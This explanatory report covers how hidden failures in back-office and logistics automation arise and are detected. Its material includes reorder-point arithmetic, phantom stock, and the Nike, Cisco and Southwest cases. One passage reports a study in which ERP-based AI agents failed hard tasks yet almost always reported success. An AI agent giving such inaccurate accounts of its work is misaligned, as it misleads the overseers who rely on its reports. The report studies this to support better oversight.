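# Overseeing AI in back-office and logistics operations: how hidden failures are detected, audited and reversed

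## What does back-office and logistics AI do, and why can its failures go unseen?

Back-office AI is software that makes or shapes an organisation's internal operating decisions, such as how much to order and from whom, when a lorry leaves the depot, which invoice to pay, and who works on Saturday. Companies and public bodies both use it. Customers and the public see the results, such as a full shelf or a late parcel, but not the decisions behind them.

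Firms reordered stock by formula long before anyone called it AI, and many now do so inside an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the shared database and programs in which an organisation records its orders, stock, payments and staff. Three kinds of program read and write those records. A fixed rule carries out an instruction that a person wrote, such as "order when stock falls to 130". A trained model derives its rule from past data, usually to predict something. A language-model agent, built around the technology behind chatbots, receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps and acts in other software, for example by querying a database or emailing a supplier.

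### One product through the chain

Supplying a supermarket's own-brand ground coffee starts with a sales forecast. The simplest forecast uses a fixed rule, such as averaging the last eight weeks' sales. A trained model also accounts for the season, promotions and the habits of each shop's customers. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can take over forecasting and most of the steps after it, in a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. In the manual process that the agents were meant to replace, category managers pulled sales figures every week or month, analysed them in spreadsheets and often emailed the results to buyers. Flowr's forecasting agent continuously updates the forecast for each product in each shop and sends it directly to the agents that monitor stock and write orders.

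Replenishment is the automatic reordering of stock when the recorded quantity falls below a set level. A fixed rule can do this, while a trained model can also adjust the level as the forecast changes. Flowr's monitoring agent compares stock records with forecasts around the clock and looks for goods close to expiry. All three depend on the recorded quantity, so if the record includes phantom stock (units that are not actually on the shelf), the system may not reorder goods when the shop needs them.

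A rule for choosing a supplier might be "the cheapest on the approved list", while a model might score each supplier on the chance of a late delivery. Flowr's purchasing agent weighs price, quality history and reliability together, calculates a quantity and drafts the purchase order with a written reason for its choice. A supplier-facing agent sends the order, agrees a delivery slot and chases suppliers who do not answer. A manager approves orders, but Bandara and colleagues are unclear about when. They say that the draft goes to the manager and the supplier-facing agent at the same time, but elsewhere that the system confirms no supplier order without a person's approval.

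Delivery can run on a fixed timetable, on a model's predicted arrival times, or on the plan of an agent that divides the incoming stock among shops and sequences the lorries. A fixed rule can handle the supplier's invoice by reconciliation, which means checking that independent records of the same thing agree, in this case the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice. Trained models read scanned invoices and flag unusual ones, and an agent can write to the supplier about a mismatch. To schedule the staff who unload the coffee, a rule allots a set number of hours per pallet, a model predicts the busy hours, and an agent can decide leave requests under a written policy.

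Each step relies on the previous step's output being correct. If the forecast is too high, the purchase order, the lorry and the Tuesday night shift will all be too large, but consistent with one another. The invoice check also passes, because the order, delivery note and invoice match, even though the extra coffee wasn't needed. The supplier may then mistake the inflated order for real demand. This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailer to wholesaler to factory. Flowr sends each agent's question to several language models and uses another model to merge the answers. This guards against a mistake by one model, but all the models use the same forecast and stock record.

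### How widely organisations use it

Official figures suggest that few firms have automated anything like this whole chain with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among firms that use AI, the most common use is sales and marketing, at 52%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), summarizing the same survey, list distribution, production and sourcing among the functions least likely to use AI. Only about a tenth of the businesses surveyed responded, though that was still about 117,000 businesses.

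European statistics show the same pattern for logistics, but less so for office work. Among Austrian firms that use AI, 38% use it for management or organising business processes, 22% in finance and accounting, and 5% in logistics, according to Statistics Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025*. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees use AI. Close to 60% of users named "improving business operations" as a purpose, but that category is too broad to show how many use AI for back-office work or logistics. Retail Week (2026) reports from the same data that about 21% of wholesale and retail businesses use AI, and that only logistics and construction firms are less likely to.

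Industry surveys report higher AI use. Distribution Strategy Group's *Distributors Reach an AI Inflection Point* (2026) puts it at 28% for demand forecasting, 22% for inventory management and 10% for warehouses. The consultancy BCG reports that 44% of companies deploy AI in supply chain management, more than in finance, HR or procurement, which is hard to reconcile with the Census ranking. Differences in who was surveyed probably explain much of the gap. The ONS notes that surveys of senior executives put AI use at around 78% of American firms because they count any use anywhere in the company. The official numbers are the better guide to how many firms use AI at all, but they are less useful for judging how many decisions it makes, since a few very large retailers and carriers handle a great deal of stock.

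Surveys of AI use may also miss some of the software that matters most here. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that just 5% of AI-using businesses report automated decision-making, defined as "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement". A reorder rule that sends its own orders fits that definition. But the government asked the question only of businesses that had already said they used AI, and its statisticians suspect that respondents understood the term in different ways. The same survey found AI built into existing business systems at 21% of AI-using businesses, and at 57% of the large ones. ONS figures show that large firms are also much more likely to be unsure how much AI they use.

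Census survey figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* may help explain this. Among the state's AI users, 16.8% had replaced existing software or equipment with AI, and 10.0% had replaced an employee's task. When AI upgrades a program that already placed the orders, no one's job changes, so people have little reason to notice the upgrade.

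Public bodies disclose more, but their disclosures have a similar gap. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The news site FedScoop reports that the count excludes the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which runs a vast supply operation. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls case-by-case reporting of AI inside off-the-shelf commercial products "impracticable" and has agencies report it in consolidated form instead. An ordering module in a purchased ERP system could well be reported this way.

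ERP vendors intend to go much further. SAP, one of the largest, promotes more than 200 specialised agents for finance, staffing, purchasing and supply chains. Three SAP engineers tested how well a coordinating program finds and directs the right agents among up to 200 simulated ones (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*). Both designs they compared did well with fewer than ten agents and worse with 200, and the engineers state that the results do not establish readiness for production.

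### A reorder point that is 20 too low

Suppose the supermarket sells 20 packs of coffee a day. A delivery takes 5 days, and the shop keeps a safety stock of 30 packs against busy weeks. The reorder point, the stock level that triggers a new order, is the expected sales during the wait plus the safety stock:

20 × 5 + 30 = 130

Now suppose that the ERP system lists a delivery time of 4 days instead of 5. The formula gives 20 × 4 + 30 = 110, so the order goes out a day late. The shop sells 100 packs while it waits, and on average 10 packs remain when the lorry arrives instead of 30. The shelf is still not empty, but the coffee will now run out if sales average more than 22 packs a day during the wait, down from 26.

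To see how long this could go on, suppose that sales over five days follow a bell curve around 100 packs with a standard deviation of 15, and that each order is for 200 packs, so a delivery comes about every ten days. With the correct record, the coffee runs out before roughly 2% of deliveries, less than once a year. With the wrong record, it runs out before 25% of them, or nine times a year. These shortages could still go unnoticed, because the average loss is only a little over two packs per delivery, some 80 packs a year out of 7,300. There is also about a 30% chance that the first four deliveries, covering 40 days, go by with no shortage.

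Safety stock hides the fault at first because it covers shortages caused by a wrong record as well as those caused by a busy week. If someone mistypes a supplier's delivery time in March, the first empty shelf might not appear until May, and by then no one connects the two. The loss is also hard to spot in any one product, since about 1% of its sales will not stand out among thousands of products, but the total can be large if the same wrong delivery time applies to everything from that supplier.

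People outside the firm can't easily help either. A shopper who finds no coffee buys another brand. The supplier receives an ordinary order for 200 packs and can't know that it should have come yesterday. Inside the firm, people blame other causes for the shortages, and they are partly right, because the shelf empties only when sales run high. The shop also now holds 20 fewer packs on average, so a manager with a target for money tied up in stock sees progress. An error in the other direction, with 6 days recorded instead of 5, would leave 50 packs in stock at each delivery. It would tie up only cash and storage space, so it could last for years.

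A silent failure is a wrong result that looks like normal completion and triggers no error message. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, show why an ERP system does not flag such failures. They built a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used ERP system, and gave 20 tasks of rising difficulty to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A typical task was to fill two customers' chair orders on time and within budget while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the final state of the database with the correct one. The Claude agent reliably scored above 80% on the easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agents stopped satisfying the constraints, but they almost always reported success whatever the outcome.

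Ivanov and colleagues trace this overconfidence to uneven feedback. The ERP system immediately returns an error when an agent misspells a field name, but it accepts well-formed entries that are badly judged, including ones that break company policy. Newer models have replaced the two tested and would presumably score higher, but they would get the same feedback from the ERP system, as would a human clerk.

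The wrong delivery time may have been correct when it was recorded. If the supplier moves to a more distant warehouse, a record of 4 days becomes false even though nobody has changed it. Trained models can become wrong in a similar way through drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a sales forecast made before a rival shop opened across the road may no longer be accurate.

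A human approver may not notice the failure either. A planner who has approved hundreds of sound orders can easily slip into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. Even an alert planner would struggle to catch the error in the coffee example, because the order has the right product, supplier, price and quantity. Only its date is wrong, and few people approving an order ask whether it should have reached them the day before.

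### Three sources of failure

A reorder point of 110 can have three causes. In the case so far, the cause is **wrong data**, meaning that the formula is right but the recorded delivery time is false.

An agent can also take the **wrong action on correct data**. The record correctly shows 5 days and 30 packs, but the agent counts the day of ordering as the first day of the wait and multiplies by 4 instead of 5. Ivanov and colleagues saw several such errors. One agent was told to buy only from American vendors. The ERP system recorded each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that accepted any vendor with a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in its name. Another agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge location that did not exist, and concluded that somebody had already thrown the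 boards away, when they were in the warehouse with all the others. In a staffing task, an agent split up an employee's holiday although the policy required consecutive days.

A system with a **wrong objective** fails even though its data and arithmetic are correct. Suppose managers tell the system to reduce the money tied up in stock but don't penalise it for empty shelves. It cuts the safety stock to 10, which gives 20 × 5 + 10 = 110. This is misaligned optimisation, in which a system does well on its assigned measure while harming what its owner or others care about.

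In practice the sources of failure overlap. A forecast made inaccurate by drift, for example, is wrong data for the purchasing program that receives it. The distinction still matters because each fault needs a different check, even though the shelf and the sales figures look the same in all three cases. Comparing the recorded delivery time with the dates on past orders and delivery notes would expose the false record. It would not expose the agent's miscount, because in that case the record is true, and someone would have to redo the calculation independently. Neither check would expose the wrong objective, because the delivery time and the calculation are correct and the stock report shows the target met. Someone has to ask whether the firm intended a target that lets coffee run out nine times a year.

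## How were past failures of automated planning discovered, and how late?

The shop that runs out of coffee is invented, but large companies have lost money in similar ways. Three left enough of a record to reconstruct what happened: the sportswear company Nike in 2000 and 2001, the network-equipment maker Cisco in 2001, and Southwest Airlines in December 2022. Their software forecast demand, planned production or assigned crews to flights. No language-model agents were involved, but companies are now starting to give them this kind of work.

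### Nike: shoes ordered twice or not at all

Nike buys its shoes from factories in Asia and has to decide what to make months in advance. American retailers placed most of their orders five to six months ahead, and these advance orders made up 86% of Nike's US footwear shipments in the year to May 2001, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001). Nike also ordered some shoes before it had firm orders from retailers. It bought two planning programs from the software company i2 Technologies, one to predict demand and the other to turn the prediction into a manufacturing plan.

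According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a magazine account based on court documents and interviews with Nike's managers, Nike connected two i2 programs to its old order systems instead of waiting for the new ERP system that was about to replace them. The two programs followed different business rules and stored data in different formats. Saving a single entry could take a minute, and the system often crashed because of the number of products. Nike's 200 or so planners can hardly have missed these faults. Other faults were harder to notice. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others, and a duplicate would have looked like any other order to a factory in Asia. The system also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* adds that some orders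 went into both the old system and the new one.

Nike had warnings before the software handled any real orders. *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002), a federal court opinion, sets out the allegations of shareholders who later sued the company. By their account, the project's managers complained repeatedly to i2 before the system went live in June 2000. Nike then placed double orders for millions of unpopular shoes and ordered too few of the popular ones. It had daily and weekly order reports, and managers met weekly to review footwear supply. In November it hired consultants to build databases that bypassed part of the software, but on 19 December it announced a strong quarter and repeated its profit target for the year.

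Investors heard about the problem on 26 February 2001, eight months after the launch. In its *Form 8-K* (2001), Nike cut its forecast for quarterly earnings from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. With about 275 million shares, the difference between the midpoints is about $45 million in profit. Nike's finance chief attributed the unexpected part of the shortfall to the new planning systems. The usual figure for lost sales, about $100 million, is less certain because it comes from press reports and does not appear in the announcement. The shareholders alleged a shortage of $80 million to $100 million in popular shoes and an excess of up to $90 million in unwanted ones.

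Part of the delay came from the long lead time for shoes. Nike says it had fixed the software by November 2000, but by then the factories already had the wrong orders. CIO reports that Nike also claimed its business did not suffer after that autumn. But in its own annual report, Nike described shortages, surpluses and late deliveries in the six months to May 2001, and said it expected to be selling off surplus shoes for about six more months.

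The other possible cause is that news travelled slowly inside the company. King dismissed the complaint, with permission to refile, because it did not show that the warnings had reached senior executives. The judge added that even executives who fully understood the manufacturing problem might not have known how it would affect earnings per share. King was ruling on what the shareholders had alleged and did not find that the executives were ignorant. Still, the difficulty is real, since a weekly report can list every late shoe without estimating the lost profit.

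The software did fail, but managers had made failure much more likely. Bill Beecher, i2's finance chief, told the magazine CFO that Nike had turned down a ready-made template for the clothing industry and customised the software until it was "under strain". Analysts in the same article blamed poor data and a technical staff already busy with two other big installations. Nike's managers conceded to CIO that they could have taken more time and trained the planners better. Demand for Nike's mid-priced shoes was weak anyway, but that played a smaller role. Nike says it spent $10 million on the i2 software, though some observers thought it was more. The $400 million often cited was the original budget for the whole overhaul.

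### Cisco: orders that were not demand

Cisco's information systems were famous. The company tried to balance its books every night, and managers could follow orders almost as they came in. According to *Exhibit 13* (2001), the financial section of its annual report, Cisco bought parts and committed to buying more based on demand forecasts.

Cisco's forecasts went wrong because orders stopped being a good guide to demand. The Associated Press' *Cisco Tops Expectations for 9th Straight Quarter* (2000) reports that the company warned in May 2000 that a parts shortage could hurt its results. By late that year it was telling customers that deliveries would take 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall*. The trade magazine MHL News reports that customers and resellers, tired of waiting, began to order from several distributors at once.

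Suppose a firm needs 100 switches and orders 100 from each of two distributors. Cisco sees demand for 200 and buys parts for 200. Its waiting list also gets longer, which gives the next customer a reason to order twice. When the first 100 switches arrive, the firm cancels the others. This is the bullwhip effect again, with a feedback loop added. Every record is accurate, because the firm did place both orders.

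Cisco added to the problem by stockpiling parts that had long delivery times. Its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2001) shows that inventories doubled in the six months to 27 January 2001, from $1.23 billion to $2.53 billion. Raw materials alone rose from $145 million to $941 million. Sales for the quarter were 55% higher than a year earlier, which justified some growth in inventory, but only about 3.5% higher than in the previous quarter. In November the company had raised its full-year growth forecast to between 50% and 60%, according to Internet News' *Investors Must Believe Their Own Eyes*.

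Orders then collapsed. John Chambers, the chief executive, said Cisco went from 70% growth to negative growth in January. On 16 April 2001, Cisco (2001) announced that quarterly sales would fall by about 30% and that it expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess inventory. The actual charge was $2.25 billion. Cisco got $187 million of this back in the next quarter, mostly because it settled its purchase commitments for less than expected.

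Software deserves less blame here than in the other two cases. Chambers compared the slump to a 100-year flood and said that "no system can protect you from that". He had a point, since CFO reports that Nortel, Lucent and other equipment makers also announced huge write-downs in the first half of 2001. But the same article calls Cisco "more irrationally exuberant than most", and an academic at Stanford's business school told MHL News that the losses would have been much smaller if managers had spotted the double orders and adjusted the forecast. Cisco would probably have had to compare the names of final customers across its distributors to spot those orders. Its fast reporting could not replace that check because it only delivered the inflated orders sooner.

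### Southwest: crews in the wrong cities

An airline's crew-scheduling software assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights within the legal limits on working hours. After a disruption, it must rebuild those assignments, which requires data on where each crew is and how many more hours it can legally work. Southwest sends many of its planes from city to city instead of back and forth to a hub, so a morning cancellation in Denver can leave an evening flight in Nashville without a crew.

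A winter storm hit the American airline industry just before Christmas 2022. According to later accounts from Southwest and its pilots' union, cancellations came faster than the software could reassign crews. Schedulers fell back on manual work and telephone calls, and crews waited for hours to report where they were. Southwest's information about crew locations therefore became more out of date, and new assignments failed because the assigned crew members were somewhere else. Southwest finally cut its timetable to about a third for several days to start again from known positions.

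Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The news site ch-aviation reports that the cancellations stretched over 11 days and that Southwest settled without agreeing with the department's findings. The settlement included a $35 million cash fine and required Southwest to provide $90 million in travel vouchers to delayed passengers over three years, Shepardson reported for Reuters in *Southwest Airlines agrees to $140 million penalty over 2022 holiday meltdown* (2023). The department's *Consent Order* (2025), which amends the original settlement, describes the fine as payable in three instalments.

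The department imposed the penalty for breaches of consumer-protection law, so its size is little evidence of how far software was to blame. Better evidence comes from WPR, a public radio station, which reports that other airlines flew through the same storm and recovered faster. The storm therefore explains the first cancellations but not why Southwest took so long to recover. The pilots' union said that it had warned management about the scheduling technology for years, which would make the collapse partly a failure to invest. The union was in dispute with Southwest and had reasons to say this, but the airline itself acknowledged that it needed better tools for reassigning crews.

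### Who knew, and when

| Case | First sign | Who discovered the failure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | Project managers' complaints to i2, before June 2000 | Nike's staff, by November 2000; investors, in February 2001 | 5 months from launch to workarounds, 8 to public disclosure |
| Cisco | Parts shortages in May 2000, then long delivery times and growing stocks | Cisco, when orders collapsed in January 2001; investors, mainly in April | 8 months to the collapse in orders, 11 to the announcement of the write-off |
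| Southwest | Warnings from the pilots' union, years earlier by its own account | Crews and passengers, during the storm | Years for the weakness, days for the collapse |

The first signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. Cisco's staff could not have known from a parts shortage alone in May 2000 that customers would place duplicate orders, and customers complain to the vendor in most software projects, so complaints alone don't show that a project is failing.

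In each case, though, people close to the work knew something important well before the company acted on it or told the public. Nike's project managers knew that the two programs did not fit together. Cisco's customers knew that they had ordered the same goods twice, but had no reason to mention it. The delay at Nike and Southwest came more from the time it took to reach or persuade someone who could stop or replace the system than from a lack of information. At Cisco, the information was scattered among other companies, so raising concerns internally would not have uncovered it.

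### What disruptions cost

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, two business-school researchers, have measured what supply-chain disruptions cost in general, whatever their cause. The working paper by Hendricks and Singhal on long-run share prices describes their earlier event study of 519 publicly announced disruptions. An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a company's shares, beyond what the market or the industry would explain:

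abnormal return = actual return − benchmark return

If a company's shares fall by 12% around the date of an announcement while comparable shares fall by 2%, the abnormal return is −10%. The announcements in the sample, made from 1989 to 2000, concerned delays in production or shipping and had an average abnormal return of −10.28%. Nike's fall to almost 37% below its high of the previous two months is not directly comparable, because it includes weeks of ordinary price movements and is not adjusted for a benchmark.

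Zsidisin, Petkova and Dam (2016) re-tested the effect for 2001 to 2012 and accounted for the cause of each disruption, because they expected investors to react differently to different causes. Hendricks and Singhal's average covers delays of all kinds, so it is not an estimate of the cost of a software failure.

Hendricks and Singhal's second study (2005) looked at operating results instead of share prices. It compared companies that had announced 885 disruptions with control companies of similar size in similar industries. In the year before the announcement, operating income fell by an average of 107%, return on sales by 114% and return on assets by 93%, according to a press release from Georgia Tech (2004), Singhal's university. Affected companies also had about 7% lower sales growth, 11% higher costs and 14% more inventory.

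The 107% figure can mislead because it is an average of percentages, and a few companies that started with tiny profits could account for a good part of it. For example, a company that goes from a profit of $1 million to a loss of $9 million has a change of −1,000%, which counts as much as ten companies that each lose their whole profit.

Companies' results had already worsened in the year before the public heard of a disruption. Many disruptions may have done damage for months before companies disclosed them, as happened at Nike. Alternatively, companies already in trouble may have cut corners and had more disruptions as a result. Georgia Tech's release attributes the fall in earnings to the disruptions, while the paper's abstract reports only an association. Comparison with similar firms removes the effect of an industry slump, but not of one company's own troubles. Both explanations are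 probably true of some companies in the sample.

### Failures that never reach the record

*The impact of supply chain glitches*, a summary of Hendricks and Singhal's study, explains that they found their 519 disruptions by searching the *Wall Street Journal* and another news source. The sample therefore could not include problems that companies fixed quietly. Other well-known cases also came to light because they became too serious to keep private. Target (over its failed Canadian stores), the chocolate maker Hershey and the trading firm Knight Capital all lost enough to have to explain themselves to investors or a regulator, and the Post Office's Horizon accounting system in Britain ended up in court. A failure as small as the 80 packs of coffee that the shop failed to sell in a year will not become public in these ways.

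Databases of AI incidents have much the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, is not representative of AI harms. The database relies on media reports, almost all in English, and volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor measure of the attention it received, because a single volunteer may have submitted most of them.

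*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass to enter an AI incident database. Somebody has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, somebody has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply, so if one incident in ten got through each filter, one in 10,000 would reach the database. The incidents most likely to get through are dramatic, new, plainly caused by AI and harmful to consumers who complain. Back-office failures have almost none of these features, and most of the silent ones would drop out at the first filter because nobody has noticed anything wrong.

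Small, lasting failures may not count as incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and that one of them also requires it to be "sudden". A reorder point that is 20 units too low all year doesn't happen on any particular date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes the same point about harm to children, where dependency on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces anything a newspaper could report.

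Trends in the databases are also hard to interpret. Public attention to AI brings in more reports even if failures stay constant, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, so they are reported less often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect.

Company filings do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that American listed companies disclose. When a filing did not mention the relevant risk, it was unclear whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. The incidents came from databases that depend on the media, so they left out failures that no journalist had heard of.

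The public record can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, how it happens, and the minimum number of cases, but not the rate, because it contains no information about what share of failures become public. If it contains three small ordering failures and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming public, about 3,000 probably occurred. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the best guess is 300,000.

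It is also a poor guide to how long small failures last. Big losses attract attention, which suggests that small ones run for longer than the eight months at Nike, and the length of a failure that is still undetected is unknown. But a clerk may correct thousands of bad orders on the day they appear, and nobody writes those up either. Staff probably catch a great many errors quickly and miss a smaller number for years, but this is a guess based on how the systems work, and nobody has measured it.

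*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends two statistical tools for showing how much the missing cases matter. One is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest rates consistent with what is known. Suppose a system places 1,000 orders in a month, and staff check the 400 that somebody has queried and find 8 mistakes. If they know nothing about the other 600, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the 600 are wrong, to 60.8%, if all of them are. If they had picked the 400 at random and found 8 mistakes, they could estimate the rate at about 2%.

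The other tool, the E-value, applies to comparisons. Suppose that highly automated companies have twice as many reported failures as others, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. Perhaps the press simply watches those companies more closely. The E-value is the strength that such a hidden factor would need in order to explain the whole difference:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4

To explain the link between high automation and reported failure, press attention would have to be associated with each by a ratio of at least 3.4. That ratio would be large in medicine, but it may not be large here, because reporters follow a few famous technology companies and rarely visit a wholesaler's purchasing department.

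Better evidence would have to come from companies' own audit data and logs of near misses, which are errors caught before they did harm. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses. Healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk*. A planner who spots a strange order for coffee will usually just correct it without reporting it.

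## What happens when an ordering system trusts wrong stock records?

The supermarket in the coffee example ordered a day late, but it did order. A wrong stock quantity can stop the orders altogether. Suppose a shop sells two jars of honey a day, the supplier takes three days to deliver and the safety stock is 2 jars, so the reorder point is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. The record shows 12 jars, but the shelf is empty, so all 12 are phantom stock. Every evening the ordering program updates the record:

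new record = old record + deliveries − sales

Suppose the stock record shows 12 units of a product, but the shelf is empty and the reorder point is 8. Nothing can be sold, so the record stays at 12. Because 12 is above the reorder point, the program places no order, and the shelf stays empty until somebody checks it.

Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, call this a replenishment freeze, and it happens once the number of phantom units exceeds the reorder point. With only 6 phantom jars, the program would order when 2 real jars were left on the shelf, and the shop would be out of honey for about two days. But a delivery adds the same number to the record and the shelf, so the gap never closes by itself, and each undetected theft widens it.

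The freeze also makes the forecast too low, because till data record sales but not the customers who wanted honey and left without it. A forecast that averages the last eight weeks' sales falls from 14 jars a week to 7 after four empty weeks, and to zero after eight. If the program recalculates the reorder point from the forecast, the reorder point drops from 8 to 5 and then to 2. Even after somebody corrects the record, the first order may be far too small, because the last two months of data show no honey sales.

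Kang and Gershwin simulated a year of sales for a product selling about 10 units a day, with a three-day wait for deliveries and a reorder point of 41 units. With accurate records, the shop failed to meet 0.5% of demand. They then removed units without updating the record. Losing one unit every ten days, or 1% of demand, left 17% of demand unmet, and losing 2.4% left more than half unmet. In the 1% case, thieves took about 36 units over the year and the shop missed about 620 sales. Nobody counted the stock until the year ended, so a real shop should do better.

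Shorter delivery times made the freeze come sooner, because the simulated manager used them to cut the safety stock. On average, the freeze came on day 349 with a two-day wait, day 225 with a one-day wait, and day 95 with instant delivery. A company that keeps less stock saves money on storage but has less protection against errors in its records.

### How many records are wrong

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one American retailer and found about 65% of them wrong. Errors were larger for products that sold in large quantities, and smaller for expensive products and those that staff counted more often. Stores that packed more stock into the same space, or carried a wider range of products, had more errors. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in errors and differences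 between stores for only 2.7%, so a few badly run stores can't explain the result.

Kang and Gershwin describe mundane physical causes of wrong stock records. A thief takes a razor, a clerk fails to notice that a delivery is short, or a shopper leaves a jar in the wrong aisle. A cashier in a hurry scans one of two similar products twice, which makes one record too low and the other too high. Counting stock can also introduce errors. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) reports in its literature review that about 80% of discrepancies at a US government supply facility in 1960 came from the procedures for correcting discrepancies.

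Rekik and colleagues found almost the same error rate, 64.7%, in 11 British supermarkets, where 39.4% of records were too high and 25.3% too low. This figure includes small errors, such as a record of 41 for a shelf of 40. Among the records that were too high, the median error was 3 units. Few errors are large enough that the record shows stock when the shelf is empty. DeHoratius and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores*, sent students to count about 500 products in each of ten German branches of the drugstore chain dm. They found 31% of the records wrong, but only 0.4% to 2.0% of products, depending on the store, had an empty shelf and a record showing stock.

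The cost of those few is uncertain. DeHoratius and Raman estimated by simulation that frozen products cost a retailer about 1% of its sales, and considered this a lower bound. Rekik and colleagues found a much larger effect in a real shop. They had all the stock in one city-centre store counted, left a similar store uncounted, and compared sales of 5,657 products for two months before and after the count. Sales in the counted store rose by about 11% relative to the other, and all of the gain came from products whose records had been too high.

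That pattern supports the phantom-stock explanation, because a busier street or better weather would have lifted sales of the other products too. The 11% figure is less certain because it rests on one pair of stores. In the counted store, 68% of checkouts were self-service, against 36% in the other, so its records may have been unusually bad. The counting team also tidied the store first and put misplaced goods back, which probably led to a few sales without any change to the records.

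### What a silent till reveals

No shop can count everything every day, but its tills offer a clue for free. If honey normally sells twice a day and has not sold since Monday, the shelf may be empty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong the clue is. Suppose that 2% of the shelves that should hold stock are really empty, which is at the top of dm's range. After some days without a sale,

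P(empty | no sales) = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × P(no sales | stocked))

Suppose a shelf has a 2% chance of being empty before its recent sales are checked. An empty shelf is certain to sell nothing, so Bayes' rule multiplies the 0.02 by 1. It multiplies the 0.98 chance that the shelf is stocked by the probability that a stocked product would go unsold. If customers arrive independently, that probability is e^(−rt) for a product that sells *r* units a day on average and has gone *t* days without a sale. For honey that sells 2 a day, the probability of three days without a sale is e^(−6), or about 0.0025, so the chance that the shelf is empty rises from 2% to 89%. For truffle paste that sells 0.2 a day, the probability is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so the chance of an empty shelf rises only to about 4%.

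| Days without a sale | Chance of an empty shelf, selling 2 a day | Chance of an empty shelf, selling 0.2 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 89% |

The probability depends on how many sales should have happened by now. Six missing sales put it at 89% for either product, but they take three days to accumulate for the honey and a month for the truffle paste. Theft also stops reorders more easily for the slow seller. If the truffle paste's reorder point is 1, two stolen jars are enough, whereas the honey needs nine.

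The probability that a shelf is empty depends on the starting share of empty shelves and the product's sales rate. If only 0.4% of shelves are empty to begin with, three days without a sale raise the probability to 62% for the honey and leave it below 1% for the truffle paste. If instead the honey now sells once a day because the season has ended, the probability is 29%. The check should use a sales rate from before sales stopped rather than the latest forecast, because the forecast falls while the shelf is empty and makes each day without a sale look less unusual.

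### Choosing what to count

Most retailers count all their stock once or a few times a year for their accounts. Many also use cycle counting, in which they choose a small part of the stock to count at a time. Chen (2021), in *Fixing Phantom Stockouts*, worked out the best policy for a simplified shop in which stock can disappear unnoticed. Under this policy, staff inspect the shelf after a set number of consecutive periods without a sale, and the ordering rule can stay the same.

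*Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) changes the ordering rule instead. Its program replaces the single number in the record with a probability for each possible quantity, and revises those probabilities after every delivery and every day's sales. As days pass without a sale, the probability of zero stock rises until the program orders more, so ordering cannot stay frozen. Kang and Gershwin tested a cruder version that resets the record to zero after any day without sales. This suits a product that sells 10 a day and almost never has a day without a sale, but it would trigger a new order for truffle paste on most days.

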